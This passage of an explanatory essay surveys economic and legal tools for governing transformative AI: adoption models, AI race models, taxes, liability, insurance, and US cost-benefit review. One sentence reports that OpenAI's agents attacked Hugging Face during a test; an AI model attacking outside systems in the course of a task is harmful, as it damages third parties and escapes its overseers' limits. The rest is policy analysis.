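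Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly a new technology should spread, whereas the example treats the decision as a single yes or no. In their model, the economy has many sectors, each of which can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. At the start, nobody knows whether the new technology will turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for instance, might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

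As long as no disaster happens, society grows more confident that none will. In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

A planner should switch a sector to the new technology when

G > b · λ · η · L

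Here *G* is the extra output from switching this year, and *b* is the current probability that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at rate λ (5% a year in the example), and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. *L* is the discounted value of what the sector would lose by being stuck with the damage instead of returning to the old technology.

Sectors where the damage would be small should therefore switch first. In the example, the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors get stuck. By the formula, the first sector should switch after about 18 years and the last after about 43. If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, the first should switch after 9 years but the last after 59. A faster-improving technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and it makes the distant future so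 valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison.

These dates are not a timetable for AI. In the example, the two technologies start out equally good, so switching brings no gain at first. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, here 4%, which rules out the 10% growth that Jones considers. And it assumes that society learns about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people might learn from early use, and Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, has found that learning from use generally favours faster adoption.

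Private companies follow the same rule as the planner but count only the damage that falls on themselves, so they switch too early. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, companies count only the square root of the true damage. If the damage in a sector would be five times its output, companies there count it as only 2.2 times. The last sector then switches after about 30 years instead of 43. Companies may also switch in the wrong order. Pervasive disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so these platforms might be among the first to adopt the technology when they should be among the last.

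A tax on using the technology can correct both errors if each sector pays its own rate, equal to the expected damage that its companies ignore. In the example, the tax on the most dangerous sector would start at 99% of its output and fall to about 14% by the time the sector should adopt the technology. The tax eventually disappears only if society learns about the danger faster than the technology improves. A single rate for every sector would delay adoption but could not change the order in which sectors adopt. A government could change that order by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date, and Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some ban of this kind always improves on leaving companies alone. Such a ban requires only a rough idea of which sectors are most dangerous, and combining it with a tax works even better.

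The model fits harms that come from using AI in schools, hospitals or power grids. It fits less well when the danger arises before anyone adopts the system. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and neither a ban on using AI in certain industries nor a tax on its users would have affected the attack.

### Racing to be first

Unlike the companies in that model, the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned ability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to that team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e*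 measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose that there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* if the AI works, so the expected gain is ε · *se*/μ. The cost is ε/*n*, because the team's own lower safety matters only if it wins. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

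s = μ/(en)

If μ is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 face a 50% chance of disaster, and five such teams face an 80% chance. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the chance is zero.

An enmity of 1 means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. This describes a company that cares only about profit and would earn nothing if it came second. Armstrong and his colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and merging projects. But mergers have limits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, though far fewer organizations can afford to train frontier models.

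In the same model, the race is more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's abilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has more reason to skimp on safety. People seem to react to their position in a similar way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in an idealized game were more likely to choose unsafe development. Their choices also depended on what their opponent had just done, so attitudes to risk alone could not explain them.

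Gans (2025), in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, concludes that a developer with better motives could not make everyone safer by reaching the frontier first. He assumes that safe AI products are possible and that some funders would sacrifice profit to pay for them. But for-profit companies can still release unrestricted products afterwards. To stop people from using those, the careful developer would have to keep competing at a prohibitive cost, so its early arrival does not deter anyone. The 2023 working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, made the stronger claim that such a developer would have neither the incentive nor the ability to do this. The published wording leaves open whether a funder as rich as a government could bear the cost. Without such a funder, a careful company needs a rule that also binds its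 rivals.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

How hard such a rule would be to establish depends on what companies would do if they trusted one another. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, compare the race to a stag hunt and argue that it is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, which comes from a parable of Rousseau's, hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any one can leave to catch a hare. Each prefers a share of the stag and settles for a hare only if he expects the others to desert. The stag stands for a pace slow enough to be safe, and the hare for a temporary lead.

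The following payoffs to one company, invented for illustration, show the difference.

| The company's choice | If the rival paces | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for the company whatever its rival does, so only a penalty or a binding contract would change its choice. In the stag hunt, the company should pace if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance rather than coercion. Someone all the players trust must verify and report what each is doing. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could do part of this work, but Landemore and Tang object that the companies would hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves. They would have a global citizens'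 assembly act as the witness instead. They also point out that the race between companies is part of a larger race between the United States and China. American companies resist binding rules by saying that China would win, so an agreement between the two governments would remove their best excuse.

Landemore and Tang assert, without deriving it, that companies and countries would prefer a shared slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when that would be true. In their model, two profit-maximizing companies choose how fast to develop AI while a threshold of safe capability rises at a steady rate. Whenever the leader is above the threshold, a disaster may strike and end both companies' profits, and the chance of this generally grows as the leader gets further above it. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high, only pacing is stable.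 In between, both are stable, and which one happens depends on what each company expects the other to do.

The race is therefore a stag hunt only in the middle range, and the companies may disagree about which range they are in. A company that thinks the danger is low will race even if it is sure its rival would wait, so an evaluator's report on the rival won't change its mind. The companies in this model also count only their own lost profits. In the example at the start of this section, a 5% risk is well below the company's limit but over 30 times the country's. Even companies that trusted each other completely could therefore agree on a pace much too fast for everyone else.

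Pacing is easier to sustain when progress on safety is faster and when companies give more weight to future profits. Secrecy makes it harder, because a company that can hide a new system before releasing it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. Armstrong and his colleagues found that information is dangerous, but in their analysis teams choose once and cannot react. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can watch each other and slow down or speed up. Frontier developers release new models every few months and can do the same, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide for them.

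In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure how much of the speed of AI development comes from rivalry. In Gan's model, three companies pass through a dangerous period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one rule sets the share of computing power that all three may spend on making AI more capable, the period lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose the strength of the rivalry so that the model would reproduce the assumed speed, which no strength could do if the risk at full speed were below about 12%.

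In Gan's model, companies race both because each wants the commercial prize for arriving first and because each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. Removing the contest for the prize would close over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. His figures imply that making each company take account of that danger instead would close about 60%, or about 80% if the risk at full speed were 25%. The shares add up to more than 100% because each factor has a stronger effect when the other is present. So making companies pay for the danger they create could slow them considerably even if the prize remained. But if only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and risk falls much less.

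### Who gives up computing power for safety

A regulator that could not slow the race might still require more safety research, but it would then have to decide where the computing power should come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) starts with a developer that spends 50% of its computing power on making AI more capable, 45% on serving customers and 5% on safety. The computing power for extra safety work can come from serving customers, which makes their service worse, or from capability research, which delays better models.

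In Gan's main case, the regulator accepts a loss to customers of up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the dangerous period. That would be enough to nearly triple the share of safety research, to about 15%, at a constant rate. Doing more of the work early is better, because anything learned early protects every later stage. The risk of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. In the rules Gan tested, also cutting capability research reduced the risk by less than one more percentage point.

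Whether customers or capability research are the better source of computing power depends on what happens after the dangerous period. If customers would then receive more than 63.5% of the computing power, a delay would hurt them a lot, and it is better to take the power from them now. If they would receive less, some should be taken from capability research too. Gan also cites one developer's accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. He concludes that for a developer like that, capability research is the better source in either case.

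The 11.5% limit is not based on weighing costs against benefits. If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk from 75% to 51% is worth $2.4 million to each person, far more than anyone would lose from slower chatbots. A planner who accepted these risk estimates would give up much more than 11.5% of the services and cut the risk below 51%. The plan also assumes that a regulator can see how a developer uses its computers and enforce the division. Gan notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, and the same work can advance both.

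### A tax equal to the expected harm

Economists usually recommend correcting an externality with a tax equal to the harm. For transformative AI, a tax has an important advantage over lawsuits because the government can collect it in advance, while nobody could sue after human extinction.

In the illustrative example, a risk of 0.1% means an expected loss of $3.3 trillion in lives. The country would still gain about $1.7 trillion, so the company should proceed. But the company could earn at most $0.5 trillion and would have to pay a tax of $3.3 trillion, so it would not proceed. The tax lowers the highest risk the company would accept from 33% to 0.015%, a tenth of the right level, because it charges the company for all the harm while nine-tenths of the benefits still go to other people. Acemoglu and Lensman avoid this problem by assuming that companies keep everything they produce. A real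 government would have to estimate the benefits to others as well as the harm, and subtract those benefits from the tax.

The tax also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Even the median superforecaster's 0.38% estimate of extinction risk would imply a tax of $12.5 trillion, more than any company could pay. A tax equal to the expected harm would amount to a ban at every prominent estimate from forecasters and researchers.

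More modest taxes avoid that result by charging for something an official can count, such as chips or revenue. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a uniform tax on such a proxy may put the wrong price on the harm. A tax on chips, for instance, would charge a company as much for an hour of safety research as for an hour of dangerous training. A broad legal definition of AI would tax harmless activities, and companies would find ways around a narrow one. Companies could also move data centres or profits to countries with lower taxes, or lobby for a version of the tax that protected established companies and shifted the cost to smaller ones.

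### Liability for more than a company can pay

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would have the courts charge developers for the harm. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that liability deals directly with the externality. Under American law, victims of an AI accident generally have to prove negligence, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Weil prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he notes that people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger are already strictly liable.

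A government needs less information to impose liability than to set a tax. A court measures the harm after it happens, and the developer, which knows the most about its own systems, has to estimate the probability of harm beforehand. A company that expects to pay for every accident has a reason to look for dangers that officials don't know about.

That reason disappears once the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A million deaths at $10 million each come to $10 trillion, which would bankrupt any developer. Weil concedes in Noema that beyond this point a company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. The company in the illustrative example already loses everything it is worth in a catastrophe. Holding it liable for the other $3,299 trillion would therefore leave its limit at one in three.

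Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that came close to being catastrophes. Suppose a careless practice has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.01% chance of killing a million people, which would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm from those deaths is $1 billion. A court could charge the company for that harm by adding $10 billion to the damages whenever the smaller accident happens, since a 10% chance of paying $10 billion is worth $1 billion. A large developer could pay that. But if the practice had the same 0.01% chance of killing all 330 million Americans, the court would have to add $3.3 trillion, and the company would again be unable to pay.

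The courts would also need an estimate of the catastrophic risk, so liability would lose its advantage over a tax for the harms that matter most. Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that some catastrophes may come without smaller accidents first. He adds that a company which pushes the frontier forward can provoke its rivals to hurry, and that no court could reasonably hold it liable for what they do. In the comments under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also accepts that a company might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely, and society would lose its warnings. He would therefore set the highest damages for accidents whose prevention also does most to prevent a catastrophe.

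Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes reducing liability for developers that volunteer to meet standards set by private certifiers, which the government would license. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over what their customers did with their models. The public gives up little if a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer anyway, and it may gain better safeguards. It gives up more in the case of accidents that cause a few billion dollars in damage, because the threat of a lawsuit does deter carelessness at that scale. The certifiers would also compete with one another, and developers could prefer the most lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the plan still depends on how well the government uses its power over the certifiers.

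### Compulsory insurance

If a company cannot pay for a disaster afterwards, the law can make it buy insurance beforehand. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a system for frontier AI modelled on nuclear power. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The law would cap their liability and require them to insure against it. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers, advise them on preventing losses and lobby for stricter regulation, as they have done for nuclear plants. Having insurers price the risk would also help because the developer that most underestimates a danger is the one most likely to go ahead.

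The cap makes the risk insurable, but the premium then leaves out any damage above the cap. Suppose a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 billion a year. If the law caps liability at $100 billion, a fair premium is only $100 million, so the developer pays for 1% of the expected harm. In the nuclear case, American operators and their insurers together cover only about $16 billion. An insurer's precautions against a $100 billion claim would also prevent some larger disasters with the same causes. Trout presents insurance as an addition to regulation. No insurer would have to pay a claim for human extinction, so competition would drive the premium for that risk to zero.

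Insurance already covers some of the smaller harms. A later paper by Trout, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, although insurers have begun adding exclusions as losses mount. Weil, too, would require insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice about one of his talks.

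*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports one expert's suggestion that developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. The members would set minimum standards, share safety research and police one another, since each would pay part of the cost of another's accident. This could also provide some of the assurance that Landemore and Tang want, because every member would have a financial reason to check that the others kept their promises. However, the mutual could not cover a loss larger than its members' combined assets, and developers could refuse to join unless a government made membership compulsory.

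### Public shares and pooled profits

Taxes, lawsuits and insurance premiums are meant to charge a company for the public's losses. Another approach is for the public to own part of the company. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies developing AGI encourage people worldwide to hold their shares, within a framework that governments define.

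If everyone in the illustrative country owned an equal part of the company and could direct its managers, the owners would also be the people at risk, and they would have reason to stop at 0.15%. But most public holdings would be smaller and give less control. If the public bought 20% of the shares and the managers continued to maximize the share price, the other owners' limit would remain one in three, because they would receive 80% of the gain and bear 80% of the loss.

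A tax on the profits from success does lower the limit, because it leaves the company's loss from a catastrophe unchanged. Taking half the gain reduces the limit from 33% to 20%. The government would have to take 99.7% to bring the limit down to the country's 0.15%, and few investors would then fund the company.

Sharing profits does more for fairness than for safety. *How to Make AI*, by the advocacy group One Project, calls for a public dividend from AI companies and the industries that AI transforms. The dividend would make real some of the compensation that is hypothetical in the Kaldor-Hicks test. It might also make voters more eager for fast AI development, since their payments would grow with the industry's profits. In the online discussion of Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a commenter objected that the proposal would legitimize an enormous windfall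 for founders and early investors who, in his view, had made extinction more likely.

Profit sharing could slow the race if the money went to rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model of Armstrong and his colleagues to study a pledge by developers to give away part of any extraordinary profits. The model's formula gives two evenly matched teams with an enmity of 1 a 50% chance of disaster. If the winner has to give the loser a quarter of the prize, coming second is worth something, and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. If the winner has to give a third, the chance falls to zero. If the money goes to the public instead, and the teams don't care what the public does with it, the chance stays at 50%. But competition law generally forbids rivals from pooling their profits, and a pool of American companies would not slow their race with Chinese ones.

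## Cost-benefit review inside government

Taxes, liability rules and compulsory insurance all need a government to impose them. The American government already has a procedure for weighing the costs and benefits of such measures, and it probably comes closer to a collective cost-benefit decision than any other institution does. Since the early 1980s, as Leiserson explains in *Reforming regulation*, the White House has required federal agencies to formally analyze the costs and benefits of most regulations with large economic effects. Officials estimate the effects, put dollar values on them and add them up across the population. The finished regulation has the force of law.

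### The path of a rule

Suppose Congress authorized the Commerce Department to regulate frontier developers, and the department wanted a rule requiring outside experts to test every new model before release. The department would have to prepare a full analysis if the rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis* (Graham 2004) gives this as the usual threshold. President Biden doubled it by executive order in 2023, but President Trump has revoked that order, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* notes.

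The analysis starts with a baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the rule. For example, a 4% chance each year of an AI-assisted cyberattack that would do $200 billion of damage (both figures are invented) gives an expected loss of $8 billion a year. The department has to compare its proposal with alternatives, usually including a stricter and a more lenient one.

| Option | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of the attack | Expected damage avoided | Net benefit |
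|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers publish their own test results | $0.1 billion | 3.8% | $0.4 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Outside tests before release | $3 billion | 2% | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Outside tests before release and during training | $6 billion | 1% | $6 billion | $0 |

Testing before release has the highest net benefit. The strictest option prevents the most damage, but its extra tests cost $3 billion and prevent only $2 billion more. The net benefit also depends on the baseline. If developers would have paid for half of the pre-release tests anyway, the rule would account for only half of the benefits and costs, and its net benefit would fall to $0.5 billion.

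If the attack might also kill people, the department would add about $10 million for each death avoided. It would then discount later effects. Suppose the tests prevented damage five years after developers paid for them. At a discount rate of 3%, the $4 billion would be worth $3.45 billion today and the rule would still pass, but at 7% it would be worth $2.85 billion and the rule would fail.

The department sends the draft rule and the analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's budget office. OIRA shows the draft to other agencies and can clear it, ask for changes or send it back. The department then publishes the proposal, collects public comments, revises the rule and submits it to OIRA again. Companies can still sue. Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that courts have struck down regulations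 that took too little account of cost-benefit analysis.

Since 2025, agencies have also faced a test that ignores benefits. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, confirms that agencies may still regulate only if the benefits justify the costs. But for each new rule that imposes costs, an agency must now identify at least ten existing rules to repeal, and the savings must cover the new costs. The Commerce Department would therefore have to find $3 billion a year in savings elsewhere, even though its rule would leave the country better off. A rule that mainly serves national security can be exempt, but if it is a binding regulation, OIRA must also agree that there is good cause to skip the usual public notice.

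OIRA's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* (2025) sets a presumptive limit of 28 days for reviewing most rule repeals, whereas other reviews can normally take up to 90 days.

### Which Circular A-4 is in force

Agencies follow the instructions in Circular A-4, and the version in force dates from 17 September 2003. The Biden administration replaced that version in November 2023, but a January 2025 executive order directed the budget office to revoke the new version and reinstate the 2003 one (White House, 2025). The White House list of budget-office memoranda dates the change to 12 February 2025 and shows nothing newer on the circular up to late June 2026.

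The choice of version affects how much weight agencies give to future costs and benefits. Under the 2003 circular, agencies calculate results at discount rates of 3% and 7%, while the 2023 version used 2% for most purposes. A $1 trillion loss 30 years from now is equivalent to a loss today of $552 billion at 2%, $412 billion at 3% and $131 billion at 7%.

The choice between the 2003 and 2023 versions of Circular A-4 also affects standing, or whose benefits and costs count. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), agencies following the 2003 version concentrate on "benefits and costs that accrue to citizens and residents of the United States" and report effects abroad separately. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* explains that the 2023 version would in some cases have included effects on foreigners living abroad in the main analysis.

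### Europe's assessment of the AI Act

The European Commission does its analysis before it proposes a law, while American review covers the regulations that agencies write but not the acts of Congress behind them. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act compared five options, from a voluntary label to binding requirements for every AI system. The Commission preferred binding requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. An internal board that checks these assessments had rejected an earlier draft.

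The Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system selling for €170,000, with up to €7,500 more for verification. It described the gains in safety and fundamental rights mostly in words, so readers had to judge for themselves whether the law was worth the cost.

The assessment also did not cover the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These rules are now the part of the Act that matters most to frontier developers, but they were not in the Commission's proposal. The European Parliament and national governments added them during the negotiations, without a comparable assessment.

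### The same procedure applied to transformative AI

In the United States, cost-benefit review begins when an agency proposes a rule. A company's decision to train a more capable model triggers no review, whatever its effects on other people, and neither does an agency's decision not to regulate the company. Officials can therefore use the review to weigh the costs and benefits of restricting AI, but nobody has to weigh those of building it. Congress could change this by making developers apply for permission, as drug companies do.

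The monetary value that analysts usually assign to a life is also unsuited to deciding whether to build transformative AI. They often derive it from yearly risks of around one in 10,000, so it should work reasonably well for a testing rule that lowers everyone's risk by about that much. But a 5% risk of extinction is 500 times as large, which is too large to value by simple multiplication.

Leaving foreigners out of a cost-benefit analysis matters less for a safeguard than for a decision to build a dangerous AI. If a safeguard is worth its cost for the American lives it protects, counting foreign lives only strengthens the case. But building a dangerous AI could look worthwhile only because the analysis left out the risk to foreigners.

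Officials can easily overlook effects that have no dollar value. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting dollar values on the health benefits of cleaner air while it looked for better methods. It said that the old figures had conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). Mondaq's *There's No Such Thing As "Cost" Analysis Or "Benefit" Analysis* quotes an EPA spokeswoman as saying that the agency was still considering people's health. Officials can indeed consider an effect without putting a dollar value on it, but if only the costs are in dollars, the total shows only a loss. The damage may be limited in this case, because the Clean Air Act directs the EPA to set its standards without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of better health.

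An AI regulator could make the EPA's argument with more justification, since nobody has measured how often AI causes a catastrophe. The 2003 circular offers a partial remedy called break-even analysis, in which officials calculate how large an unknown benefit would have to be for the rule to pass. In the Commerce Department example, outside tests cost $3 billion a year. The deaths of all Americans would be a loss of $3,300 trillion, so the tests would be worthwhile even if they lowered the yearly risk of extinction by only one in a million.

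Opponents of the rule could make the same kind of argument. About 3 million Americans die each year. If the tests delayed by a single day an AI that would halve the death rate, roughly 4,100 more people would die, a loss of $41 billion. Even a 10% chance of such a delay would outweigh a year's testing costs. The result would then depend on two speculative probabilities. An agency could get a clearer result by leaving both out, but it would then be answering a much narrower question.

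Formal analysis would also leave out some of the largest economic effects, because it treats a payment from one group to another as a transfer, in which the gain and the loss cancel. Leiserson's example is a 2024 campaign against tax avoidance by large partnerships, which the Treasury expected to raise over $100 billion in a decade. When the Trump administration proposed to reverse one part of it, the only economic effect in the official analysis was a saving of $163 million in compliance costs. By the same convention, if AI moved $1 trillion a year from workers' wages to the owners of AI companies, the change would count as zero. Leiserson would exempt tax and benefit rules from the requirement, so that agencies could analyze who gains and who loses instead.

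The procedure is also slow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2009 that 16 rules it had examined took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. A rule drafted for current AI models would probably take effect after developers had moved on to newer ones.

Agencies can move faster in an emergency. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a rule on Covid-19 vaccination and testing at large employers in November 2021, two months after President Biden announced it. The Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022 because Congress had not clearly given the agency that power. An agency would therefore need legal authority from Congress first, and Congress has no deadline for granting it.

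### The case for spending more

Shulman and Thornley want governments to apply cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks, including those from AI. They think the interests of people alive today are enough to justify spending much more on reducing these risks. Many longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, go further and argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent vast numbers of future people from living. Shulman and Thornley object that a government that accepted this argument would have to impose extreme sacrifices on the living for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject those sacrifices.

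They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Based on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. If the combined risk is the same in every decade, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

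Their proposed programme includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 5 of the world's 9 billion people dying in a catastrophe, this reduces each American's risk by about 0.055 points. The rest is ordinary arithmetic:

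0.055% × 330 million people ≈ 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

They deliberately chose unfavourable inputs. The $7 million is the bottom of the range used by the Department of Transportation, whose main figure is $11.8 million, and 7% is the higher of the two official discount rates. They also assume the government pays everything at the start and receives all the benefits at the end. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would still go to Americans already alive. With the department's main figure, a 3% rate and what they consider a more realistic reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are 20 times the costs.

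The weak point is the estimated reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of the possible worlds that fit our evidence. No experiment can check this judgement. On their cautious inputs, the programme breaks even at about one in 1,600, which leaves some room for error, but not much. The 1% risk of death makes the claim more plausible but does not enter the calculation directly.

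The case for AI safety research alone is stronger. Of the roughly $320 billion they itemize, about $300 billion is for biosecurity and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. By their formula, $10 billion would be worth spending if it had a one in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe during the decade. That is about $1 billion a year, or a few thousandths of one percent of GDP, so the case does not depend on the much larger and less certain shares of GDP that Jones calculated. However, the AI items are mostly research, and developers can ignore the results.

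Counting the benefits to people in other countries would justify more spending. On the cautious figures, an intervention that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but Shulman and Thornley think it could be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. They would also include what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges that would help survivors rebuild civilization.

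Shulman and Thornley first blame psychology for governments' failure to make what looks like a good investment. People find it hard to grasp how likely and how large a global catastrophe would be. They also describe a collective action problem. Everyone would benefit from a safer world, but a person who campaigns for it bears much of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit. Politicians and regulators also have little to gain, since most voters do not know about the risks and won't reward them for reducing those risks.

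This explanation fits how regulatory review works. Agencies must analyze the rules they propose, but nobody has to search for worthwhile rules or programmes that no agency has proposed. Shulman and Thornley hope that longtermists will campaign for them. They point to a 2022 Senate bill requiring a detailed assessment of global catastrophic risks, which Congress later adopted as part of a defence law. That was a success, but an assessment is only the first of the four steps, and it doesn't oblige Congress to spend anything on reducing the risks.

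### Acting without knowing the odds

Other lawyers doubt that governments should wait for a calculation. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm when delay might have irreversible consequences. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that this is already a general principle of international law. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law and conclude that states have a duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They think existing regulation deals only with narrower concerns such as privacy and consumer safety.

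The argument has some appeal because governments could not use disagreement among researchers as an excuse for inaction. But its legal basis is uncertain. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle. When the European Union relied on it in a dispute over hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's appeal body declined in 1998 to decide whether it was a general principle of international law. The duty also would not specify how much a government must do. Druzin and colleagues start from a general agreement that the risk of extinction is not zero, which would be true whether the risk was one in ten or one in a billion. The best-known statement of the principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, calls for "cost-effective" measures, so governments would still have to consider costs.

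John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued against regulating AI in his 2010 essay *Accelerating AI*. He thought a worldwide ban would be nearly impossible to verify, and a country that held back would leave the lead to less scrupulous ones. He also expected better AI to help society foresee and manage other dangers. Instead, he wanted governments to fund research on "friendly" AI, meaning AI that would not harm people.

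His subsidy would easily pass Shulman and Thornley's test. His case against regulation is weaker than it was, since training a frontier model now requires data centres that are hard to hide. The argument about rival countries is still strong against a ban, but much weaker against a testing rule that delays each release by a few weeks.

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, has long criticized the strict version of the precautionary principle because every option carries risks. Banning AI might deprive people of cures, so a rule against all serious risks would forbid the ban as well as the technology. In his 2021 book *Averting Catastrophe*, he defends a narrower rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin makes most sense when officials cannot assign probabilities, one possible outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding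 it does not require giving up too much or create another catastrophe.

Transformative AI meets the condition about catastrophe, and arguably the one about probabilities, since experts' estimates range from well below 1% to over 50%. Whether it meets the condition about cost depends on the policy. Outside testing at $3 billion a year would clearly qualify. A permanent ban might not, if Bostrom is right that AI could cure ageing, because the ban would then forfeit most of the lives that such a cure would have saved.

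## How governments have decided about frontier AI so far

Outside testing of new models is cheap enough to meet most of the criteria that lawyers and economists have proposed, and in 2026 the American government tried to arrange some. That attempt and the efforts of Congress, the states, the European Union and the United Nations show how the steps of a collective decision work in practice. In each case someone had to estimate the effects, some people's gains and losses counted for more than others', and the result bound only some companies or none. In real governments, some people can also stop a decision before it takes effect.

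### An order cancelled and then signed

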